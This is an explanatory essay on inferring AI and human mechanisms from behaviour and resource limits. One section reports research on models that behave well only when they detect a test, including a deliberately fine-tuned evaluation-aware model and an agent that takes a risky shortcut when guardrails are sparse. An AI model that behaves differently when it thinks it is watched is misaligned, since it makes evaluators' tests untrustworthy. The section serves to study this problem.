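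Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found one likely cause in the tokens. Training started with an unrelated random vector for each of the 7,000 bins, so nothing marked bin 3,500 as the neighbour of bin 3,501. Even after training, the best linear estimate of position from these vectors had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. The model may store positions in a more complicated form, but a calculation of distance would have had to start from a poor representation of space.

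They then trained new transformers on simpler orbits around a fixed sun, using ordinary numbers instead of tokens, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from the activations with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They concluded that the first network fits an ellipse to the past path and continues it, as Kepler might have done, while the second works out the sun's pull and uses it to move forward one step at a time, like Newton. The first network also made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing between them by accuracy alone would have picked the one that doesn't use the force law.

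A network may not use every quantity that researchers can read from its activations, but a further behavioural test could help show which ones it uses. Suppose something knocks the planet onto a new orbit halfway through the sequence. A network that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions should keep making errors until all 100 positions come from the new orbit, whereas one that computes the force from the last two positions should recover almost immediately. Undisturbed orbits would distinguish the two networks much less clearly, however many the experimenters used.

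### Centaur and human choices

Researchers can also fit a model to human behaviour in the hope of learning about people. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this on a large scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Their model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than established psychological models in almost every experiment. It could also predict choices when a task's cover story or structure was changed.

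In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (*National Science Open*), Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University then altered the instructions given to Centaur. In one condition they removed the task description, and in another they replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. A model that followed this order, as a person would, should choose J every time and no longer predict the original participants' varied choices. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted those choices better than the psychological models did, although it generally did best with the original instructions.

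The earlier choices in a transcript may explain this. Someone who has picked J in eight of the last ten rounds will probably pick it again, whatever the task is about. So part of Centaur's success may not depend on understanding the task. Liu and Ding's results do not show that Centaur ignores instructions altogether, since changing the instructions usually made its predictions worse.

Even a perfect fit would establish only weak equivalence between Centaur and people, and only for choices in experiments like these, because a network with 70 billion weights can imitate the results of many different mental procedures. A good fit is more useful for finding what psychological theories miss. If Centaur can predict choices that a theory treats as random, the theory leaves out a regularity. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way to improve a simple model of how people choose between products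 from expert ratings. The improved model is a better candidate for the human mechanism than Centaur, because it specifies steps that psychologists can test in other ways.

### Systems that behave differently under test

The researchers in all these experiments assumed that a system's behaviour under test is a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examines what follows if it isn't. He asks whether a model's good behaviour in tests can establish that it is aligned, meaning that it conforms to the intended norms in every situation.

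Its main theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The candidates include models that respond to signals correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts.
3. At least two candidates behave identically in the tested situations but differently in others.

No test limited to those situations can tell these two candidates apart. In the proof, the probability of a test conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's replies. Both sets of probabilities are the same for the two candidates, so every possible test record has the same probability under both, and the likelihood ratio is always 1.

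The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption and would hold even for models that could not detect tests. The theorem resembles Moore's observation that an investigator can always add states to a machine, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result. The second assumption makes the rival candidate more plausible, because ordinary training could produce a model that behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test, whereas a machine that counts 1,000 presses and then reverses its light is contrived. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent contexts without the signal.

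In a toy example from the paper, an agent crosses a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A second relies on the guardrails to find its way. A third is trying to save steps, so it counts the guardrails and takes a risky shortcut if there are few. All three can pass the test. In actual use, only half the layouts have guardrails, and the last two agents get into trouble, the second because it is incompetent without guardrails and the third because it chooses the shortcut. An evaluator could have discovered this by removing the guardrails from some of the test layouts.

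Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and use. Let *I* be the amount of information that a model's inputs carry about which of the two settings it is in, measured in natural units and with both settings equally likely. Let *V* be the largest difference between the settings in the probability of any set of actions. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If *I* is 0.005, for example, *V* is at most 0.1, so the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two settings. Evaluators can lower this limit by making their tests resemble ordinary use. But a difference of one percentage point could still matter if the action is very harmful.

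Unlike Anderson's two theories of imagery, Santos-Grueiro's candidates would lead to different behaviour in some situations, and an evaluator who tested one of those situations would see the difference. It is hard to know when the tests have covered enough situations, but information about a model's size, training or internals could help.

### Whether belief requires more than behaviour

Some researchers want to know whether a model has beliefs or is intelligent, as well as how it will behave. They disagree about whether one could ever tell from its behaviour that it has beliefs or is intelligent.

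Grzankowski argues that behavioural tests alone could not show that a language model is intelligent. He is criticising a 2023 study in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks and credited it with "sparks" of general intelligence. Many of the tests drew on research with humans and animals. Such tests work for children, he says, because we already know that a child's brain resembles an adult's, but we have no such knowledge about a language model. A mimic might also pass them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply for every possible conversation, much as a calculator could look up every answer in a table. Grzankowski thinks the relevant kind of intelligence requires internal states that represent things and that influence what the system does because of what they represent.

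Grzankowski gives the example of the language model GPT-2 Small completing a sentence that mentions a shopping trip by John and Mary and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model answers "Mary", as a person would. Researchers who studied its internals concluded that it finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. Grzankowski does not count this as understanding the verb "give". Once somebody has proposed this procedure, a behavioural experiment can test it. In "John and Mary went to the shops. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a bottle of milk to", both names occur twice, so the procedure leaves no name to output, while any reader would say "Mary".

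Konigsberg also holds that behaviour is necessary but not sufficient, and that better benchmarks of the same kind would not change this. Part of this disagreement is about wording, because Konigsberg counts transfer to new domains and the effects of irrelevant sentences as evidence about process, although researchers observe both entirely through inputs and outputs. So Konigsberg is mainly objecting to scores that count correct answers, and this objection would not undermine Sperling's experiment.

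Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a model can identify beliefs without a close study of its behaviour in varied circumstances. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Both states can guide action and fit with the person's other assumptions, so an internal state that does these things could be either. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence but not to a change in the practical stakes alone, while an acceptance may vary with the stakes.

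They support this with a case from neuroscience. When some weakly electric fish meet, they alter their electric fields to avoid jamming each other. Scientists first studied this response with signals applied to the whole fish, and did not realise that prey produces much narrower signals until they observed the fish hunting. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

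The two sides disagree about what internal methods have in fact found so far. Friedman and Duede think that classifiers trained on activations are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance. Grzankowski is more hopeful, because researchers who altered the apparent record of the board inside an Othello-playing transformer changed its moves accordingly. He sees a real spark of intelligence in this, if the researchers have interpreted the result correctly. Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello networks made little use of the board when learning new tasks. Both results could be right, since a network might use a record of the board to choose moves and for nothing else. Whether that would count as believing that a square is black depends partly on how widely available a belief must be.

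Other disagreements are about what "belief" means. Suppose Block's machine and a system that reasons would behave identically in every possible situation. They have the same beliefs if believing something means being disposed to act and respond to evidence in certain ways, but Block's machine has none if belief requires an internal state that has its effects because of its meaning. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because both sides could know every fact about how the two systems work and behave and still disagree about what counts as a belief.

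Friedman and Duede largely set aside whether language models have mental states, and do not adopt the first definition. They argue that many practical questions don't depend on the answer. They cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for their opinions on issues such as a ban on single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose single-use or reusable utensils. After the models had read about an issue or debated it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. This result gives users a reason to be careful with long conversations, whether or not the models believed anything.

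Friedman and Duede concede that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard the resulting slower progress as appropriate caution. Konigsberg sees the same limit as a reason to study the process that produces the behaviour. For example, a hospital may use a diagnostic system on a patient whose combination of symptoms appears nowhere in the medical literature. The system's record with other patients is a poor guide unless the hospital also knows whether the system works out what the symptoms mean together or matches them to earlier cases.

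## Limits set by memory, depth and time

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine with a stored reply for every conversation. Programmers list every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, they might use only the answers that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and repeats the process.

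This machine would pass a one-hour Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block thinks it still has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

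Block concludes that even a complete capacity for sensible conversation does not prove intelligence, because how a system produces its replies also matters. He does not require the system to work as people do, and thinks Martians who behaved like us but processed information differently could be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A more practical question for an investigator of mechanisms is whether any real system could work like Block's machine.

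### The size of a complete table

Block knew the table would be enormous. He cited an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence.

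He also suggested that a small table with some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as a bored or inattentive person. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rejects this because the argument works only if the table is exhaustive. Nobody can say whether a program that relies on unspecified tricks would be unintelligent.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test an exhaustive table could pass. He assumed that English carries about 5 bits of information per word, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. At 200 words a minute, that makes about 16.7 bits per second, so a conversation of *t* seconds can go in about 2^(16.7*t*) ways. If the table needs at least one bit for each, a store of *S* bits is enough for

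t = log₂(S) ÷ 16.7 seconds

Shieber imagined a store as large as the universe, with one bit in every cube whose sides are a Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. It would hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, for which the formula gives a limit of 36.6 seconds. Making its radius ten times larger would add less than a second. Because no signal travels faster than light, much of the store would be too far away to consult, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit would be 5.6 seconds.

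The same kind of count applies to a language model. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights can store at most 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, however training arranges the weights, and it probably stores a good deal less.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small transformers store. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each token carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty is left, and the other ten count as memorised.

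As the researchers added more strings, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, or 36,000 of the strings. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, since training may not find the best way to use the weights.

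Other experiments gave lower values. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per weight for invented facts, and only 0.7 after they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for another family of transformers trained on random labels.

These differences hardly affect the argument. At 3.6 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model would store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. This extrapolates to a model 50,000 times larger than any Morris and colleagues trained on random strings. But even if the model could use all 16 bits of every weight and each table entry took only one bit, the table would be more than 10⁸⁰ times too large.

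The table would not fit in the model even if it left out the gibberish that makes up most of the 10⁹⁴ prompts. By Shieber's estimate of 5 bits per word, about 10³⁰ prompts of 20 words are plausible. Block's figure of 10¹⁵ sensible sentences is much lower, but the model would still have only one bit for every 280 of them. A table of next tokens for every possible two-token prompt would fit, at about 40 billion bits. A table for three-token prompts would need over a hundred times as many bits as the whole file contains.

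The table could be smaller if many prompts shared an entry or if a rule generated some entries from others. But the system would then have to work out which prompts belong together or apply the rule, so it would no longer be just looking up answers. The count therefore rules out a complete table with a separate entry for each prompt, but it doesn't show which procedure the model uses instead.

It also leaves room for a lot of memorisation. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. The calculator's table of a million products would take fewer than six million weights at 3.6 bits per weight. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a large model computes these products just because a table of all possible conversations would not fit.

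Testing on a random sample can show whether a system relies on a table that covers only part of a task. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, considers a judge who draws *k* questions at random from a large set. If a system can answer less than half the set, the probability that it answers more than three quarters of the sample is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. This bound holds only if the judge samples the whole set evenly. Users and published tests tend to repeat familiar questions, which a model is especially likely to have memorised.

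Conversely, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the number of weights in closed models from how many facts they can reproduce. Such an estimate depends on the number of bits per weight, which varied by more than a factor of four in the experiments above.

### Depth and serial steps

Depth limits how many steps a system can carry out when each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer with 12 layers can chain at most 12 rounds of attention in a forward pass, however long the text is. The pass involves a great deal of arithmetic, but most of it happens in parallel.

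William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a standard transformer can solve, in a single forward pass, only problems in a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ is defined using circuits of *threshold gates*, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. A problem is in TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it with the same number of layers for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its cube. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, as they do on real hardware.

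TC⁰ includes many problems, such as multiplying two whole numbers of any length, but probably not tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that this tracking problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through arbitrarily long series of rearrangements.

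The result depends on that belief, which nobody has proved. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it does not rule out a particular model that handles every sequence of up to 100 moves. It is less useful to an investigator than the count of table entries, which applies directly to a model of known size.

Other kinds of tracking are easier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) classifies them by how each update acts on the state. If every instruction turns a light on or off regardless of the light's current state, the final state depends only on the last instruction, which attention can find in one step. The effect of swapping two cups, however, depends on what is under them, and therefore on all the earlier moves. The most general class in the hierarchy covers everything that a finite-state machine like Moore's can track.

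A model can get around the depth limit by writing down intermediate results. Within a forward pass, the last layer's output cannot feed back into the first layer, but once the model writes a token, that token becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. If a 12-layer model writes the new arrangement after each of 100 moves, it has to apply only one move per pass, and the full computation can run through up to 1,200 layers in sequence. Five objects have 120 arrangements, so a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can identify one. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a slightly modified transformer can simulate any finite-state machine if it can write a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input.

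The content of these tokens matters. If the model has to write a row of dots before answering, it gains more positions where it can compute in parallel, but the dots carry no results back to the first layer, so the longest chain of computation is still 12 layers.

An investigator studying a closed model may not know whether these limits apply. The developer may not have published the number of layers, and some designs run the same layers several times. An LSTM updates its summary after every token, so its chain of steps grows with the text. The product may also generate hidden reasoning or pass the problem to another program. If a closed model displays only the correct final arrangement after a thousand moves, the investigator cannot conclude that one forward pass computed it. A delay that grew with the number of moves would suggest hidden intermediate steps, although longer prompts also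 take longer to process.

### How models track shuffled objects

Even in a single forward pass, a model can track more moves than it has layers if it combines the moves in groups. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and we swap the first two places, then the last two, then the first two, then the last two. Applying these moves one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

A quicker way is to combine the moves in pairs. The first two moves together send the front object to the back, and so do the last two. Sending the front object to the back twice turns ABC into CAB. A system can combine both pairs at the same time and then combine the results, so this takes two rounds. Each further round doubles the number of moves covered, so seven rounds (2⁷ = 128) are enough for 100 moves.

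In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas investigated which method transformers learn. They generated a million sequences of 100 moves, with separate sets for three and five objects. Each move could be any rearrangement of the objects. For most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text, to give the arrangement after every move. The model could not write intermediate results and read them back.

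They considered four algorithms. The table shows how many layers each would need for 100 moves, if a layer can combine two moves or groups of moves. It also shows what researchers should be able to read from the activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained for that purpose.

| Algorithm | Procedure | Layers for 100 moves | Arrangements a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | apply one move per layer | 100 | 6% at layer 6, 7% at layer 7 |
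| Parallel | work out the whole result at once | a fixed number | all of them from an early layer |
| Associative | combine neighbouring groups of moves | 7 | 64% at layer 6, all at layer 7 |
| Parity-associative | find the parity at once, and the rest by combining groups | 7, plus a few for the parity | as for associative, but parity much earlier |

The *parity* of an arrangement is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to reach. With three objects, the even arrangements are ABC, BCA and CAB, so knowing the parity rules out three of the six possibilities. A model can compute parity in a few layers because it only has to count how many of the moves are odd.

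The depth limit counts against the sequential algorithm, which would need 100 layers. The parallel algorithm exists for three objects but probably not for five, for the reason Barrington's work suggests. A transformer could follow either of the remaining two algorithms with both three and five objects, so the depth limit does not distinguish between them.

Li and colleagues found that some models matched the associative algorithm and others the parity-associative one. The share of arrangements their probes could read grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. In the parity-associative models, the probes could read the parity several layers before they could read the full arrangement.

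The researchers also ran the models on sequences with a different first move and copied in activations from the original sequence to see whether the original answer returned. At deeper layers, they had to copy a longer stretch of the sequence to restore that answer, as expected if the models use the associative algorithm. In the parity-associative models, copying at intermediate layers produced answers that were partly right but had the wrong parity.

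The two kinds of model also differed in their attention patterns. In the parity-associative models, some attention components in the early layers concentrated on odd moves. For three objects, the clearest example gave odd moves significantly more attention than even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative models, the highest figure was about 3%.

Behaviour could also distinguish the two types, but only on long sequences. Both worked almost perfectly up to about the length they had trained on, and then failed abruptly. As sequences grew longer, the parity-associative models still got the parity right for some length after they had started getting the arrangement wrong, while the associative models started getting both wrong at the same length. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained five models on gradually longer sequences. All five got both parity and arrangement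 right at 25 moves, and the difference between the types appeared only when the researchers extended the sequences to 50.

The order of the training examples alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. Pythia models pretrained on text usually learned the associative algorithm, while those that started from random weights usually learned the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Model size made little difference.

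None of the models appeared to use the parallel algorithm for three objects, although it would have fitted within their limits. A resource limit can rule out a mechanism, but the system need not use the remaining mechanism that needs the fewest resources. Li and colleagues also note that a model following one of their algorithms would have to pass these tests, but passing does not prove that it follows that algorithm exactly. They leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow events in a story.

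### Serial and parallel processing in people

The time a transformer takes for one forward pass reveals little about its algorithm, because the model runs every layer whether the problem is easy or hard. People take longer on some problems than others, and psychologists have used these differences as evidence about mental steps since the nineteenth century.

The depth limit has a rough human counterpart. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard noted that a neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, while people can recognise a picture or a word in about half a second. That leaves time for only about 100 neural steps in a row. A theory of recognition that requires thousands of successive steps must therefore be wrong, at least if each step requires a neuron to respond. But billions of neurons work at once, so many theories fit within this limit,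 and experimenters need finer measurements to choose between them.

In 1966 Saul Sternberg published an experiment on how people search their short-term memory. Participants memorised between one and six digits, then saw a test digit and pulled one of two levers to show whether it had been in the set. Their average response time rose in a nearly straight line, by about 38 milliseconds for each digit in the set:

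time ≈ 397 + 38 × number of digits

Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time, and that each comparison takes 38 milliseconds. The remaining 397 milliseconds of the response time are spent on everything else, such as seeing the digit and moving the hand.

He also concluded that people go through the whole set even after finding a match, because each extra digit added about the same time to "yes" and "no" responses. If people stopped at the match, they would make an average of 2.5 comparisons for a set of four when the answer was yes, and four when it was no. Each extra digit would then add only half as much time to "yes" responses as to "no" responses.

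A parallel search can produce the same straight line. James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that a system that compares all the digits at once, with a limited capacity shared among them, can produce exactly the same times as a serial one. Suppose a serial comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average and is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has already lasted. A set of three digits then takes 114 milliseconds on average.

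Suppose the parallel system starts all three comparisons together, each at a third of the speed. Each is a third as likely to finish in the next millisecond, but there are three of them, so the first finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. The system then divides its capacity between the remaining two, and the next finishes 38 milliseconds later on average. The last comparison gets all the capacity and takes another 38 on average. The average total is again 114 milliseconds, and the two systems have the same full distribution of times. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, however many trials the experimenter runs.

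The straight line does count against a simpler parallel system in which each comparison keeps its own speed regardless of the others. The search ends when the slowest comparison finishes. Under the same assumption about chance, that takes an average of 38 milliseconds for one digit, 57 for two and 79 for four, so each extra digit should add less time than the one before.

To separate serial from parallel processing, experimenters can vary two parts of a task independently. Imagine that a person watches for two lights, one on the left and one on the right, each of which can be bright or dim. Detecting a bright light takes 200 milliseconds, detecting a dim one takes 300, and everything else takes another 300. The predicted response times in milliseconds are:

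| Process | Both bright | Left dim | Right dim | Both dim | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, respond after detecting both | 700 | 800 | 800 | 900 | 0 |
| Parallel, respond after detecting both | 500 | 600 | 600 | 600 | −100 |
| Parallel, respond after detecting either | 500 | 500 | 500 | 600 | +100 |
| Parallel with shared capacity, respond after detecting both | 700 | 800 | 800 | 900 | 0 |

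The last column measures whether dimming the left light has the same effect when the right one is dim as when it is bright:

contrast = (both dim − right dim) − (left dim − both bright)

In a serial process the delays add up, so the contrast is zero. In a parallel process that waits for both lights, the second delay adds no time, because the person is already waiting for the other dim light. Real detection times vary from trial to trial, but the predicted contrast in average times is still zero for a serial process, negative for one of the two simple parallel processes, and positive for the other. In 1995, Townsend and Georgie Nozawa published a general theory of such designs that also uses the whole distribution of response times.

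These predictions depend on *selective influence*, the assumption that dimming the left light changes only how long it takes to detect the left light. The process with shared capacity violates this assumption. It detects a dim right light after 500 milliseconds if the left light is bright, but after 600 if the left light is also dim, because a dim left light uses capacity for longer. Its predicted response times match those of the serial process, so the ambiguity that Townsend found in Sternberg's task returns.

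Experimenters can partly check the assumption of selective influence. Dimming a light should make slow responses more common throughout the distribution, and a result that broke this pattern would count against the assumption. Finding the pattern doesn't prove selective influence, because the shared-capacity process would produce it too. The experimenters need some other reason to think that the two lights do not compete, just as Anderson's critics needed independent evidence about the speed of mental operations.

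Townsend and Mario Fifić applied this kind of design to memory search in 2004, using sets of two items and varying how easily people could distinguish each one from the test item. They found strong evidence of serial search in some cases and parallel search in others, and the results varied with the person and the delay before the test. Averaging over all participants could have hidden these differences, much as averaging over Li and colleagues' models would have mixed two algorithms.

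## What training reveals about mechanism

Li and colleagues trained transformers to track shuffled objects. Each model learned one of two algorithms, and the order of the training examples alone could determine which one it learned. A system's history can therefore be evidence about its mechanism. The developers of a language model know much of its history because they chose the training text and the *objective*, the quantity that training improves, while outsiders often know only the outline.

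People often argue that because developers train language models to predict the next token, the models only match shallow patterns in text.

### From objective to mechanism

During pretraining, the penalty for each token is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Suppose the text reads "412 × 7 = 2,884" and the answer is a single token. A model that gives the answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that token, and a model that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The loss depends only on this probability, so a network that stores the product and a network that calculates it have the same loss if they assign the same probability. The training objective therefore cannot distinguish between weakly equivalent systems.

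The argument also depends on the premise that training finds only shallow patterns when it lowers this loss, which is true in some cases but not all. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from 0 when they reach 113. The network soon answered its training sums almost perfectly but failed on sums it had not seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, with the objective unchanged, it began to get the unseen sums right as well.

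Good predictions of text also don't prove that a language model has a model of the world the text describes. A transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted positions almost perfectly but showed no sign of Newton's law.

The premise about next-token prediction is also out of date for many current models, because their developers add reinforcement learning on whole answers. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program gives each complete response a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 or −1 if it is not. Training therefore reinforces the words in a correct response, even those that would be rare at that point in ordinary text.

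The same change in a model can affect its expected reward and its pretraining loss very differently. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the expected reward hardly changes, but the pretraining loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained directly for correct answers had very poor perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text. Such a model still produces its output one token at a time, but predicting the next token is no longer all it was trained to do.

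Reinforcement learning doesn't show that a model reasons, either. The checking program gives the same reward to a response that computes 2,884, one that recalls it, and one that reaches it through two errors that cancel out. Much of the mechanism may also date from pretraining. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) suggests, as one possible explanation of its results, that rewarding whole answers favours coherent multi-step strategies by strengthening structure the model already had. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models' solutions stayed within the abilities of their base models, and argues that the main gain is steadier performance when a prompt is reworded. If that is right, the effects of next-token prediction should still be visible in reasoning models.

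### Embers of Autoregression

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training objective to predict where models would make mistakes. That objective is autoregression, which means predicting each token from the ones before it. They expected models trained this way to be sensitive to probability even in tasks where it should not matter. They predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task is in internet text, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text and, to a smaller extent, how probable the input is.

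They derived this from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

If a model had learned the code perfectly, the first factor for a coded word that stands for "chanted" would be zero for every other word, and the second factor would have no effect. An imperfect model might instead estimate the first factor as 0.6 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", which differs by one letter. If "changed" is 100 times more probable in the sentence, the product of the two factors is about 17 times larger for "changed". GPT-4 made this mistake with a sentence about names that were "chanted for security reasons". McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model calculates the two factors, because their analysis is at Marr's computational level.

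Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as ROT13, to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A shift of 12, ROT12, is no harder to decode, but ROT13 is over 100 times more common online. GPT-4 correctly decoded the ROT13 version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It decoded the ROT12 version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

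Of the 25 possible shifts, GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of sentences correctly for the three most common (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% for each of the others, including 12. Its accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With ROT13, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences and 13% when they were improbable strings of words. When encoding, it got 21% of probable sentences right and 11% of improbable ones.

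The same pattern appeared in other tasks:

| Task for GPT-4 | Common version | Accuracy | Rarer version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | shift of 3 | 76% | shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | from first letters | 76% | from second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse order | 32% |
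| Sort numbers | descending order | 80% | ascending order | 82% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last two rows compare sorting words with sorting numbers. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but they mention descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. If sorting backwards were simply harder for GPT-4, it should also have done worse at sorting numbers in descending order than in ascending order. In a counting example from Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, a number that people write less often.

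These results confirm the predictions but don't show that next-token prediction in particular is the cause. In the later journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on tasks it had encountered more often.

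The results are harder to interpret as evidence about the mechanism. Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* reports a 2024 talk in which Thomas Griffiths, one of the researchers, concluded that ChatGPT does not shift the letters. The results are strong evidence against a single general procedure that takes the size of the shift as an input, since such a procedure should work about as well for a shift of 12 as for 13. GPT-4 is also unlikely to have memorised whole coded sentences, because the test sentences came from a news site and few people would have posted them in ROT13. It may have learned a separate table of 26 letter pairs for each common shift, or it may have had a general procedure that it could not carry out without writing down intermediate steps.

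Akshara Prabhakar and colleagues tested the last possibility in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) by asking models to work through shift ciphers step by step. They chose these ciphers because the number of steps varies separately from how common the task is. A model that moves along the alphabet one letter at a time should make more mistakes on longer shifts, while a model that relies on familiarity should do best on common ones. They found both effects, and GPT-4's accuracy also varied from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer. A single model can therefore combine a real procedure with memorised material, so the question of which one it uses is badly posed.

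In the journal version, Anthropic's Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that its method is more general than GPT-4's, but it was still most accurate on a shift of 13.

### Reasoning models and later tests

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early test of whether reinforcement learning removes these effects. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that it reduced them but did not remove them. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It decoded ROT13 and ROT12 about equally well for highly probable messages, but did better on ROT13 for less probable ones.

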